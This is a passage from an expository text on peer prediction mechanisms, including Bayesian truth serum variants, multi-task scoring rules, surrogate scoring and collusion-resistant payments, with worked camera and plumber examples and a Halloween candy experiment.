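The theorem requires a common prior and respondents who care only about their average score. It also requires that two people draw the same inference from their own opinions if they hold the same opinion, and only then. Psychologists have good evidence for the rough pattern, since people who hold an opinion or have a habit tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Researchers named this the "false consensus effect" in 1977 and took it for a bias, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a rational person would also treat her own case as evidence.

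The pattern does not hold when everyone already knows how common a characteristic is. A woman learns nothing about the share of women in the country from being one, so the serum gives her no reason to report her sex honestly. One remedy is to combine the question with one about a characteristic whose frequency is less well known. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, suggest asking for sex and favorite drink together, and for a prediction of how common each combination is.

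People can also give the same answer for different reasons. An expert and a layperson who both answer "yes" may expect quite different answers from others. The designer can then offer four answers ("expert, yes", "expert, no" and the same for non-experts), though respondents must then predict the shares of all four. Respondents who consider themselves unlike everybody else are harder to help. Someone with eccentric political views may take her own opinion as a sign that most people hold the opposite one, so she no longer expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common.

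The other major assumption is that the crowd is large enough. How large it must be depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of a 2012 paper) gives an example with three people who each receive a "high" or "low" signal. With probability 0.7, the world is in a state where 80% of signals are high. Otherwise, only 10% are. A person with a high signal thinks there is a 76% chance that another person's signal is high, while a person with a low signal thinks the chance is 34%.

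With only three people, each comparison estimates the share of "high" answers from one other person's report. Prelec's formula for finite samples adds one imaginary "high" and one imaginary "low" to avoid shares of zero, so the estimate is always 2/3 or 1/3. If the other person says "high", the estimate of 2/3 is below the 76% she predicted. If she says "low", the estimate of 1/3 is just below the 34% she predicted. "High" therefore looks surprisingly rare in both cases, and "low" gets the better information score. A person with a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for honesty and +0.30 for lying.

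In a very large crowd with the same beliefs, she would expect an information score of 0.13 for honesty and −0.33 for lying. (Witkowski and Parkes print 0.19 and −0.24. They set the share of high signals at 76%, her average expectation, when it will really be either 80% or 10%.)

### Versions for small groups

The robust serum of Witkowski and Parkes works with three or more people, as long as the question has only two possible answers. Like the original, it asks each person for an answer and a prediction of other people's answers. Suppose the respondents are Ann, Bob and Carol. To score Ann's answer, the designer adjusts Bob's prediction to reflect what Ann said, then tests the adjusted prediction against Carol's answer.

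Witkowski and Parkes call this adjustment "shadowing". If Bob predicted a share *y* of "high" answers, let *d* be the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*. The adjusted forecast *f* is *y* + *d* if Ann said "high" and *y* − *d* if she said "low". The designer scores *f* by the quadratic rule, which gives 2*f* − *f*² if Carol said "high" and 1 − *f*² if she said "low". Ann also receives a score for her own prediction, by the same rule and against Carol's answer.

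With the beliefs from the example above, suppose that Ann received a high signal and that Bob and Carol are honest.

| Bob's signal | Bob's prediction | Forecast if Ann says "high" | Forecast if Ann says "low" | Ann's belief about Carol if she knew Bob's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.764 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.795 |
| Low | 0.339 | 0.678 | 0.000 | 0.664 |

In both rows, the honest answer brings the forecast closer to what Ann would believe, so she doesn't need to know which row she is in. In the first row, for example, the honest answer gives 1.000, which is 0.205 away from 0.795, and the lie gives 0.528, which is 0.267 away. Her expected score for the answer is 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies.

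This works because, under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes *q* and has to submit *f* loses (*q* − *f*)² on average, so from a limited set of forecasts she always prefers the one nearest *q*. The logarithmic rule doesn't have this property. The method also relies on Bob's prediction always lying between what Ann would believe with a high signal and what she would believe with a low one, which it does because he has seen one signal and she would have seen one more. Raising his prediction by *d* therefore puts it closer to the higher belief than lowering it by *d* would, and the reverse holds for the lower belief.

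The quadratic rule also keeps each respondent's total payment between 0 and 2, whatever anyone reports. In the original serum, a respondent who predicts that nobody will give some answer faces an unlimited penalty if somebody does. A designer with a fixed budget and at least four respondents can leave one out at random, score the others, and give the remaining money to the one left out. Since three people are enough, the designer can also score respondents in groups of three and publish each group's answers once that group has finished, whereas under the original serum the designer has to keep all answers secret until the survey closes.

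Like output agreement, the robust serum has trouble when people's impressions are more fine-grained than the two available answers. Frongillo and colleagues found that some cutoffs between "low" and "high" are still equilibria, but that respondents' beliefs, rather than the designer, largely determine where these cutoffs lie.

For questions with more than two answers, Radanovic and Faltings found a simpler formula that needs only two people. If Ann's answer matches Bob's, she receives 1 divided by the share of people Bob predicted would give that answer; otherwise she receives nothing. She also receives a separate payment for her own prediction, calculated with a proper scoring rule.

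| Ann's answer | Chance that Bob observed it | Share that Bob predicts for it if he did | Ann's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Under plain output agreement, she would say 1, her best guess of Bob's answer. Dividing by Bob's prediction removes the advantage of popular answers but makes the payments uneven. If Bob gives an answer he expected from only 2% of people, a match pays 50.

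The formula also assumes what Radanovic and Faltings call the *self-predicting* condition, that people who hold an opinion predict a higher share for it than anyone else does. With two answers, according to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), this only means that signals are positively correlated. With three or more it can fail, for instance if Ann thinks that others measure with a bias. Radanovic and Faltings also prove that a mechanism that scores answers and predictions separately needs some such assumption when there are three or more answers. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) drops the condition by linking the two scores, penalizing people who give the same answer but make different predictions. This mechanism works for small groups and, if priors are smooth enough, for answers on a continuous scale.

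### Choice matching and Bayesian markets

Choice matching, from the second 2019 paper by Cvitanić and colleagues, doesn't use information scores. Each respondent's pay is a weighted average of her own prediction score and the average prediction score of the other people who gave the same answer. She gets nothing if any of the possible answers was chosen by none of the others, which stops people from all giving the same answer. A buyer who saw "l" predicts 54% "h", so she wants to be grouped with people who also predicted 54%. Those are the other buyers who saw "l", and she joins them by answering honestly. The method works even if people with the same opinion make only roughly similar predictions. The second task doesn't have to be a prediction. A company testing a new product could let respondents choose a gift from its existing range and sometimes give them the gift chosen by someone who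 rated the new product the same way. The method can go wrong when one group is known to predict better than the rest. Cvitanić and colleagues point out that in a survey about occupations, a respondent might claim to be a labor economist to share in the labor economists' scores.

Bayesian markets replace the prediction with a single offer to trade. In Baillon's design (*Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, 2017), respondents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether their camera worked well. The organizer creates an asset that will be worth one dollar times the share of "yes" answers, and draws a price at random between zero and one dollar. People who said "yes" may buy at that price, and people who said "no" may sell. The organizer takes the other side of each trade, but sells to the "yes" group only if most of the "no" group want to sell, and buys from the "no" group only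 if most of the "yes" group want to buy. Buyers who saw "h" think the asset is worth 71 cents and those who saw "l" think it is worth 54, so trades happen only at prices in between. A person who saw "h" but said "no" could only sell, and would want more than 71 cents, a price at which the "yes" group won't buy, so lying earns her nothing. Honesty earns her about 1.5 cents on average, half the square of the gap between the two valuations. For her to expect a dollar, the asset would have to be worth up to about $65 per person. The organizer bears the risk of such large stakes and must expect to lose money overall. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) extends the idea to answers that take effort to find, and *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) extends it to forecasts of events that will never be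 settled.

### What each version costs the respondent

| Method | Fewest respondents | Possible answers | What the respondent does besides answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | A large crowd, of a size that depends on the prior | Any number | Predicts the share of every answer, and may end up owing money |
| Robust serum (Witkowski and Parkes) | 3 | Two | Gives one percentage |
| Version for more answers (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) | 2 | Any number | Predicts the share of every answer, and accepts very uneven pay |
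| Choice matching | Number of answers plus 2 | Any number | Predicts the shares, though most people can skip this in a large survey |
| Bayesian markets | 4 | Two | Accepts or refuses one trade |

Predicting other people's answers is the main burden on respondents. *Eliciting health beliefs*, a 2026 article on health surveys, argues for considering other methods because this prediction adds to respondents' mental load and makes the payment less transparent. A question with two possible answers requires a respondent to predict one percentage, but a five-point scale requires four, and many people have never thought in percentages. The payment formula is also a burden. Baillon observes that most studies using the serum didn't explain the payment to respondents at all, so those respondents had to trust that honesty would pay. Trading an asset is easier to follow, since anyone can check afterward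 what the asset was worth.

The robust serum is the better choice for a yes-or-no question with a modest number of respondents. The original serum is more useful in a large survey with several possible answers, or when the designer also wants to know which respondents are best informed.

All five methods rely on a common prior, or on something close to it. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) shows how to do without a common prior when the designer has several similar things to ask about. For example, a customer who has just spoken to a call center bets on whether the employee who helped her has a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee picked at random. If she was satisfied, she should bet on "higher". She and other customers may disagree about how easy customers are to please in general, but this affects both employees equally, so it doesn't change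 the comparison. She doesn't have to state any percentages, and she only needs to have had the same expectations of both employees before she called.

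## Using many similar questions in place of predictions

The call-center bet works without a common prior because the customer compares two similar employees. A designer who asks many similar questions can make the same kind of comparison from the answers alone, so nobody has to bet or report a prediction. Researchers call this way of scoring answers a *multi-task mechanism*.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed an early and simple mechanism for settings such as online courses, where students grade one another's work. Two students who pass every assignment will always agree. If the designer sees only one assignment, they can't distinguish this from two careful graders reaching the same verdict. With several assignments, the designer can subtract the agreement between grades given to different work from the agreement between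 grades given to the same work.

Suppose Ann and Bob both rate camera A, Ann also rates camera B, and Bob also rates camera C. Each gets a point if they agree about A, and loses a point if Ann's answer about B matches Bob's answer about C. If both are honest, they both say "h" about the same camera with probability 0.4625 and both say "l" with probability 0.1625, so they agree with probability 0.625. They agree about different cameras with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, so honest raters each earn 0.08 points on average. Two raters who always say "h" each earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who answer by tossing coins also average zero, however biased the coins are.

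The rater who saw "l" did better by lying under output agreement, but she does better by telling the truth in a version where each report counts once toward the reward and once toward the deduction. If she says "h", she has a 54% chance of matching a peer on this camera and a 65% chance of matching a peer on a different one, so she loses 0.11 on average. If she says "l", the chances are 46% and 35%, so she gains 0.11 on average.

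In the original peer prediction method, the designer fixes how likely a peer's "h" must be before a rater should say "h" herself. With the logarithmic scores, this cutoff was about 63%. With many similar questions, the cutoff is instead the actual share of "h" reports. If signals are positively correlated, that share always lies between the probabilities that the two kinds of rater assign to a peer's "h", so the designer doesn't need to know the prior. Kong (2019) points out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that the raters don't need to share a prior either, provided they all expect the questions to be alike.

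A rater who makes no effort earns nothing on average. If trying a camera takes a dollar's worth of time, a multiplier of 12.5 covers it by paying an honest rater an average of $1 per camera. But she will sometimes owe $12.50. The simplest way to avoid negative payments is to add $12.50 to every payment, which raises the average to $13.50, compared with $8.76 for the single-question scheme that used the prior.

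The reward for effort also depends on how varied the items are. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a true quality, high or low, which a careful rater identifies with probability *p*. The average score per question is then 2 × (2*p* − 1)² × P(high) × P(low). (The paper's final formula omits the first 2, although it follows from the expression the paper starts with.) For raters who are right 90% of the time, this is 0.32 if half the items are high and only 0.06 if 95% are. Someone looking for rare offensive images among thousands of harmless ones therefore has little to gain from looking carefully, unless the designer scales up the payments.

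Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if raters differ in ability and change their strategy from one question to the next. If each question also has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted rater who is honest and right more than half the time, full effort and honesty are essentially the only equilibrium. The designer doesn't have to know who the trusted raters are.

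### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, paying for exact matches can encourage people to blur the distinctions between them. Suppose two graders call essays "weak", "fair" or "strong", and each uses these grades 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. On 12% of essays, the first says "weak" and the second says "fair". If their grades were unrelated, this would happen 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The difference is +0.03. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, collect these differences in what they call the Delta matrix:

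| | Second grader: "weak" | "Fair" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: "weak" | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Fair" | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| "Strong" | −0.08 | −0.07 | +0.15 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, the graders' average pay is the sum of the entries where their reports match. Honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.24. If both call every weak essay "fair", the two entries of 0.03 also count, and the graders earn 0.30.

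The *correlated agreement* mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues removes this temptation by treating two answers as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. "Weak" and "fair" now count as a match, both on the shared essay and in the deduction. Honest graders score the sum of all the positive entries, which is 0.30. No strategy can score higher, because a strategy only changes which entries are added up, and honest answers already include every positive entry and no negative one. A grader who always gives the same answer scores zero, because their score adds up entire columns of the table, and each column sums to zero.

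This guarantee is called *informed truthfulness*. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the signal pays strictly less. *Strong truthfulness* also requires honesty to pay strictly more than every other strategy, except a relabeling that all respondents share. The essay example doesn't meet this standard. The rows for "weak" and "fair" have the same pattern of signs, so a grader who calls weak essays "fair" loses nothing. Shnayder and colleagues think informed truthfulness is enough in practice, since a grader who has read the essay has no reason to misreport its quality. They also prove that no other score based only on the signs is strongly truthful in more cases. For some patterns of correlation, even a designer who knows every entry exactly can't find a strongly truthful score of this type.

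They examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions, to see how common the problem is. Plain matching is strongly truthful only if each grade makes every other grade less likely. That was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with four or five. This is because a grade of 2 out of 5, for example, also makes a 3 more likely. Correlated agreement avoided indistinguishable grades in roughly half of the questions. These figures assume that the students' actual grades were close to their honest opinions.

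The designer needs to know only the signs in the table and can estimate them from the reports, for example by splitting the questions into two halves and using the signs from each half to score the other. Graders have little to gain by distorting the estimate, because the true signs already give honest graders the highest possible pay. But a small sample can produce wrong signs, so the guarantee becomes approximate. In Shnayder and colleagues' proof, the number of questions required grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and with the inverse square of the error the designer will tolerate.

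### Paying for the information in a report

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck gave a more general account of why such scores work. They proposed paying each respondent the *mutual information* between her reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. It is the average of

ln( P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*)) )

over the pairs of answers *x* and *y*, and it is zero if the reports are unrelated. For honest camera raters it comes to 0.015.

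A respondent can round her signal, scramble it or ignore it, but her report can't reveal more about the peer's report than the signal did. This is the *data processing inequality*. For example, if a rater who sees "l" tosses a coin to decide what to report, the mutual information falls from 0.015 to 0.006. Honesty is therefore her best strategy whatever her peer does, which is close to the guarantee that a weather forecaster gets from a proper scoring rule. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a mechanism "dominantly truthful" if it has this property and if honesty also pays strictly more than uninformative reports when the others are honest. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the approach works for any finite set of answers, however the signals are related.

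However, the designer sees only a sample of reports, and because mutual information involves a logarithm, no payment formula for a fixed number of questions can average exactly to it. Kong's 2019 paper solves this by replacing mutual information with a determinant, which involves only multiplication and subtraction. If a table has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* in its bottom row, its determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The determinant is zero for unrelated reports. For the probabilities of the camera raters' answers, it is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.04.

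To pay Ann and Bob, the designer divides the cameras into two groups and, for each group, makes a two-by-two table counting how often each pair of answers occurs. Suppose that in the first group both say "h" about three cameras, both say "l" about two, and only Ann says "h" about one. The table's determinant is 3 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 6. If the second group's determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, Ann and Bob each receive 6 × 3 = 18 points. If Ann always says "h", one row of each table is empty, so both determinants are zero and she gets nothing.

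On average, the payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the matrix of underlying probabilities. Any strategy that Ann applies to every question multiplies that determinant by a number between −1 and 1. If she tosses a coin whenever she sees "l", the number is 0.5, so her average payment falls to a quarter of what she would get by being honest. Every strategy except honesty and consistent relabeling lowers her average payment.

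The method requires at least twice as many questions as possible answers, which means four for yes-or-no questions and ten for five-star ratings. The designer doesn't need to know the prior or the signs of the correlations. Kong shows that the scores can also rank raters by accuracy, without knowledge of any true answers, if at least three raters give informative reports and their errors are independent.

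But four questions is a theoretical minimum. In practice, the designer needs many more, because payments at the minimum are extremely noisy. With four cameras, an honest rater gets nothing about 95% of the time and otherwise gets 1 or −1. Her average payment is 0.0064, so the designer would have to multiply payments by 625 to cover four dollars' worth of effort. With six essays and the three grades above, the average is about 0.00004.

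Raters may also see all their questions before answering any, as a student with a stack of essays does. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) proves that honesty is still a best response if the other raters use the same strategy on each question. But two raters who agree in advance to answer "h", "l", "h", "l" each receive 1 point for certain. In Frongillo's example, honest raters average a quarter of a point, although they always see the same thing.

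A rater who knows how the designer has grouped the cameras can also halve her work by trying one camera in each pair and reporting the opposite answer for the other. In the four-camera example, this earns the same 0.0064 on average as trying all four. If the designer instead forms the groups at random afterward, this strategy earns half as much.

### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

When the questions have true answers, the designer can treat a peer's report as a faulty measurement of the truth and correct for its errors. Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed *surrogate scoring rules* from this idea.

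Suppose Ann forecasts whether a camera is good. Under some proper scoring rule, her forecast would earn *G* if the camera is good and *B* if it is bad. Bob says "l" for 15% of good cameras and "h" for 45% of bad ones. The designer pays Ann (0.55*G* − 0.15*B*) / 0.40 if Bob says "h" and (0.85*B* − 0.45*G*) / 0.40 if he says "l". Averaged over Bob's possible answers, Ann's payment is exactly *G* if the camera is good and exactly *B* if it is bad. She should therefore forecast honestly, just as if the designer were going to learn the truth.

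The designer has to estimate Bob's error rates first. If several people rate each camera and make independent errors at the same rates, their reports are enough to do this. In the running example, one rater says "h" 65% of the time, two raters both say it 46% of the time, and three all say it 35% of the time. From these three numbers, the designer can calculate the share of good cameras and both error rates. The same numbers also fit a second solution in which "good" and "bad" trade places, so the designer must also know that raters tend to be right.

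Estimating these rates accurately takes many questions, and the guarantee is only approximate with a finite number. The payments also become very large if peers are barely better than chance, because the 0.40 in the formulas is 1 minus the two error rates, which approaches zero as reports become uninformative.

### Limits on what any score can do

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, study which problems a multi-task mechanism can solve. They represent the designer's knowledge as a set of possible relationships between signals, and look for a payment formula that makes honesty strictly best under all of them.

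If swapping the labels on Ann's signals turns one of these possibilities into another, no formula can make honesty strictly better than label-swapping in both, however many questions the designer asks. An honest Ann in the first case produces the same data as a label-swapping Ann in the second, so the two must earn the same. Kong's determinant score has this limitation. To exclude relabeling, the designer must know something more, such as that the raters' answers are positively correlated.

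Zheng and colleagues also give an exact condition for scores that reward each answer separately, as correlated agreement does. For any frequencies of the other people's answers, the beliefs that go with each honest answer must fall into separate regions, and the boundaries between these regions can move only in a restricted way as the frequencies change. The camera raters meet this condition because the boundary is the share of "h" reports.

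The third result applies when two respondents make independent errors and the designer is unsure how accurate they are. These scores can then elicit the respondents' full set of probabilities for the true answer, but not a simpler summary. For example, if there are three possible quality levels, the designer can't ask only for the expected quality.

Later work established how many questions an exact guarantee requires. The one payment that Aznag and colleagues found for four yes-or-no questions equals the squared determinant in expectation. It is still the only one with five questions, but others become possible with six. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends this to questions with any number of answers and proves that the 2019 score uses the fewest questions possible. GPT-5.5 helped develop part of the proof, and the main results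 have been formalized in the proof checker Lean.

The 2026 paper also shows that some informative reports cannot be rewarded. If Ann rates on a five-star scale and Bob answers yes or no, Ann's average payment is zero under any formula that meets the conditions. The same happens with three answers if the third behaves like a coin toss between the other two.

A designer can avoid these problems by accepting a weaker guarantee. Kong describes a payment that needs only four questions for any number of answers, and that discourages relabeling and reports that ignore the signal. But it doesn't discourage merging answers. If one of the essay graders calls every weak essay "fair", the average payment rises from 0.051 to 0.068.

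The determinant score also assumes that people's impressions are no finer than the answers they can give. Frongillo and colleagues found that when impressions are finer, honesty is generally no longer an equilibrium. In addition, the guarantees apply only to average scores, and respondents may care about something else. For example, if a teacher gives a bonus to every student whose score passes a cutoff, honesty has to improve the chance of passing, wherever the cutoff is. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* looks for scores with this property and concentrates on simple ones, such as averages of agreement scores, because complicated formulas rarely have it.

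### When questions are alike enough

Mixing unlike questions brings back the problem of the passenger on the delayed plane. Suppose half the cameras are from a premium brand that 90% of buyers like, and half from a budget brand that 30% like. Overall, 60% of reports are "h". A buyer who dislikes her premium camera may still think another buyer of the same model had an 85% chance of liking it. Since 85% is above the 60% cutoff, she does better by saying "h".

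A mixture like this can also make scores misleadingly high. Suppose that within each brand, raters' impressions are pure noise. Two raters agree about the same camera 82% of the time if it is a premium one and 58% if it is a budget one, or 70% on average. Their reports on two cameras chosen at random agree 52% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.18, which is more than twice what the honest raters earned in the original example, even though their reports contain no information about a camera except its brand. Raters who don't try the cameras and say "h" for every premium one and "l" for every budget one earn 0.50. The brand is a shared signal that raters can easily observe and report in place of their experience.

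The designer can check for this by taking the comparison questions from the same brand, which brings both scores down to zero. If it isn't clear how to group the questions, the designer can try several groupings. A score that drops sharply when the comparison questions become more similar came mostly from differences between the groups. Mixing different kinds of questions can also hide real information. Two viewers with the same taste in action films and opposite tastes in comedies may agree no more often than chance overall, so they would earn almost nothing for honest reviews.

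These methods work best for large batches of one kind of item, such as essays on the same assignment or pictures for the same labeling task. Each person should rate several items in random order, without knowing which answers the designer will compare. For yes-or-no questions with positively correlated answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score is the easiest to explain and calculate. Correlated agreement is better for grades on a scale, especially if the designer can learn from an earlier batch which grades are correlated. The determinant score is useful when the designer doesn't know how the answers are related but can ask each person dozens of questions. Surrogate scoring requires true answers and several raters per item. If researchers each answer only one question, such as whether they have ever made up data, the designer can't compare answers across questions and still needs prediction reports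 or a known prior.

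## Checking which dishonest strategies the score also rewards

Each of the scores described so far has a truthful equilibrium, but a group of raters might still earn more by coordinating on a dishonest strategy. Before using a score, the designer should therefore calculate what raters would earn under the other strategies the group could settle on.

Under the original peer prediction method with logarithmic scores, if the camera raters all say "h" whatever they saw, each earns −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. A rater who switches to "l" alone earns −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. Always saying "l" is also an equilibrium. Each rater then earns −0.77, less than honest raters average, but one who switched to "h" alone would earn −1.24.

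The designer can unknowingly change which of these equilibria pays best. The cheaper version of the scheme pays $11.92 for a match on "h" and $19.99 for a match on "l". Under it, raters who always say "l" collect $19.99 each without having to try the camera, more than twice the honest average of $8.76.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain that whenever a payment rule makes honesty an equilibrium by comparing one yes-or-no report with one other, having everyone always give the same answer is also an equilibrium for at least one of the two answers, and it pays more than honesty because the reports always match. Constant answers are also hard to eliminate, because if nobody else's report depends on what they saw, a rater's own experience doesn't help her predict those reports and she has no reason to use it.

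There are usually more equilibria than these. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that the original method has between seven and nine when there are two possible answers and signals are positively correlated. The camera example has seven: honesty, the two constant answers, and four in which raters choose some of their answers at random. In one of these four, about a fifth of the raters who saw "l" say "h", and the average score rises to −0.59. Jurca and Faltings leave such strategies out of their analysis because raters are unlikely to hit on exactly the right probabilities.

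### Swapped answers and surface features

Multi-task scores award no points for constant answers, but they can reward other dishonest strategies. Suppose all the camera raters swap the labels, saying "l" when they saw "h" and "h" when they saw "l". They agree as often as honest raters do, both about the same camera and about different cameras, so they earn the same 0.08 points. A lone honest rater among them would average −0.08.

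Swapping labels is a fairly mild problem. It pays no more than honesty and takes some coordination, so raters have no reason to prefer it. The reports also still contain all the information, which the designer can recover by working out whether the labels are swapped.

The more serious problem is that raters can report a feature they all see, as they could with the premium and budget brands. The feature can even be unrelated to quality, such as color. If half the cameras are silver and half are black, and everyone says "h" for silver and "l" for black, two raters always agree about the same camera and agree about different cameras half the time. Each earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, more than six times what honest raters get, without trying the cameras. If only one rater reports her real experience, she averages zero because her reports are unrelated to everyone else's.

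| What all the raters do | Average under the original method | Is it an equilibrium? | Average under the multi-task score | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | −0.63 | Yes | 0.08 | Yes |
| Always say "h" | −0.34 | Yes | 0 | Yes, but departing costs nothing |
| Always say "l" | −0.77 | Yes | 0 | Yes, but departing costs nothing |
| Swap "h" and "l" | −0.76 | No | 0.08 | Yes |
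| Report the color | −0.55 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |

The more sophisticated multi-task scores give even larger rewards for reporting the color. The mutual information between two raters' reports is 0.69 if they report the color and 0.015 if they report honestly. Under the determinant score, raters who report the color earn 39 times as much as honest ones.

This doesn't contradict the proofs that no strategy earns a higher score than honesty under these methods, because those proofs assume that each rater has only one signal about each item. Prelec's guarantee about the other equilibria of the truth serum rests on the same assumption. The assumption is false for cameras with a visible color or essays with a visible length.

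### Making unanimity pay badly

Several researchers have tried to remove the constant answers or make them unattractive. Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least three others and pay the most when all but one of those others match it. Honest customers sometimes disagree even about a good product, so they earn this payment fairly often, while people who all say the same thing never do.

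In their example, clients think a plumber has an 80% chance of being good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%. If honesty has to beat lying by at least a dollar, the cheapest payments based on a single comparison are $1.54 when two clients both say "good" and $2.62 when both say "bad". Honest clients average about $1.40, so they would earn more if they all said "bad" every time.

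An earlier paper, *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, calculates collusion-resistant payments for four clients. A client earns $6.29 for saying "good", or $12.37 for saying "bad", if exactly two of the other three say the same. A client who contradicts three unanimous others gets a tiny bonus, and every other combination pays nothing. If all four say "good", none of them is paid, so each would rather say "bad" and collect the bonus. Honest clients average about $1.82, so the protection against collusion costs some 40 cents per report. The payments are also much less regular, because an honest client gets nothing about three times in four.

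To make honesty worthwhile, the scheme must pay more for "bad" than for "good" when a certain number of the other clients report "good", and more for "good" when some higher number do. Neither number can be zero or all of the other clients, because then everyone always giving the same answer would again be an equilibrium. The scheme therefore needs four clients, so that each has three others and the two numbers can be one and two. With only three clients, each has two others, and one is the only number available.

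How well this works depends on what the colluders can arrange. If they can assign different roles in advance, for example three who always say "good" and one who always says "bad", no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium. The designer can still ensure that no such arrangement makes everyone better off than honesty would. If clients compare notes after the plumber's visit and before reporting, no payments can make honesty strictly best. Once a client knows the other three reports, the same answer pays her more however her own visit went.

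Jurca and Faltings also consider groups in which some clients always stay honest. Across 5,000 randomly generated problems, protecting against collusion by up to a third of the clients added almost nothing to the cost, but protecting against larger groups quickly became expensive. Once more than half collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. One person who controls several accounts and can pool the money is more expensive to deter. In theory, a single honest report from someone else is enough to deter that person, but the payments become very large.

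Kong and colleagues accept that constant answers will remain equilibria and make them pay less. They first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals. Then they fine each rater whenever all the other raters give the same answer. Her own report doesn't affect this fine, so the fine doesn't change what she should say.

Suppose each camera has 21 raters, and the designer keeps the payments of $11.92 and $19.99 but fines a rater $15 whenever the other 20 all agree. Raters who always say "l" now earn $4.99. Honest raters face the fine only about 2% of the time, so their average falls from $8.76 to $8.47, which leaves $7.47 after the cost of their effort. With only three raters, the other two would agree by chance 62.5% of the time, and the same fine would take honest raters' average below zero. Kong and colleagues calculate that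 at most 30 raters are needed for a product that might please anywhere from 50% to 90% of buyers.

The fine also penalizes raters who report the color, but only if they all see the same color. Suppose the color is slightly ambiguous and each rater misreads it one time in ten. The other 20 raters then all agree only 12% of the time, so raters who report the color still average about $11.26 with no effort.

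Both methods require the designer to know the prior, and the results cover only questions with two answers. Kong and colleagues' method also requires one answer to be more likely than the other under the prior, because otherwise the designer can't tell honest reports from reports with the two answers swapped.

A designer with many similar questions can avoid these requirements by using the mutual information score, under which raters can't gain by degrading their signals, a property called *information monotonicity*. This property doesn't rule out swapped labels. It also doesn't stop raters from reporting a surface feature, such as a camera's color, instead of their experience with the camera. The color is a separate signal, not a degraded version of that experience, and raters' reports of it can have high mutual information.

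### An experiment with Halloween candy

An equilibrium matters in practice only if people reach it. According to *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), Miller and colleagues expected raters to settle on honesty because raters can rarely communicate and many prefer to tell the truth, but there was little evidence for this. Gao and colleagues tested it with about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

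The players imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween. One type of house gave out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other gave out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid them according to their claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' past claims. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules first, and the instructions made clear that players could claim either candy.

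The researchers tried four payment rules and used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from their claims. The last two rules are of the kind Jurca and Faltings designed, with four players per group.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if everyone makes the same claim | Expected pay for honesty | Actual average pay | Games that ended in constant claims | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
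| Matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | $1.13 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Both kinds of match pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.87 | Under 5%, with one player claiming the opposite of the other three | None |
| Unanimity pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.57 | Under 2% | None |

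Under the first rule, only 8% of groups began with everyone claiming M&M's, so in most groups that ended up doing this, players learned it by watching one another's claims. The second rule was supposed to make coordination harder by removing the obvious favorite. But 55% of the candies were gummy bears, and many groups used that as their cue, as some players said in the exit survey.

The rules meant to discourage unanimity did so, but they didn't produce honest groups. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

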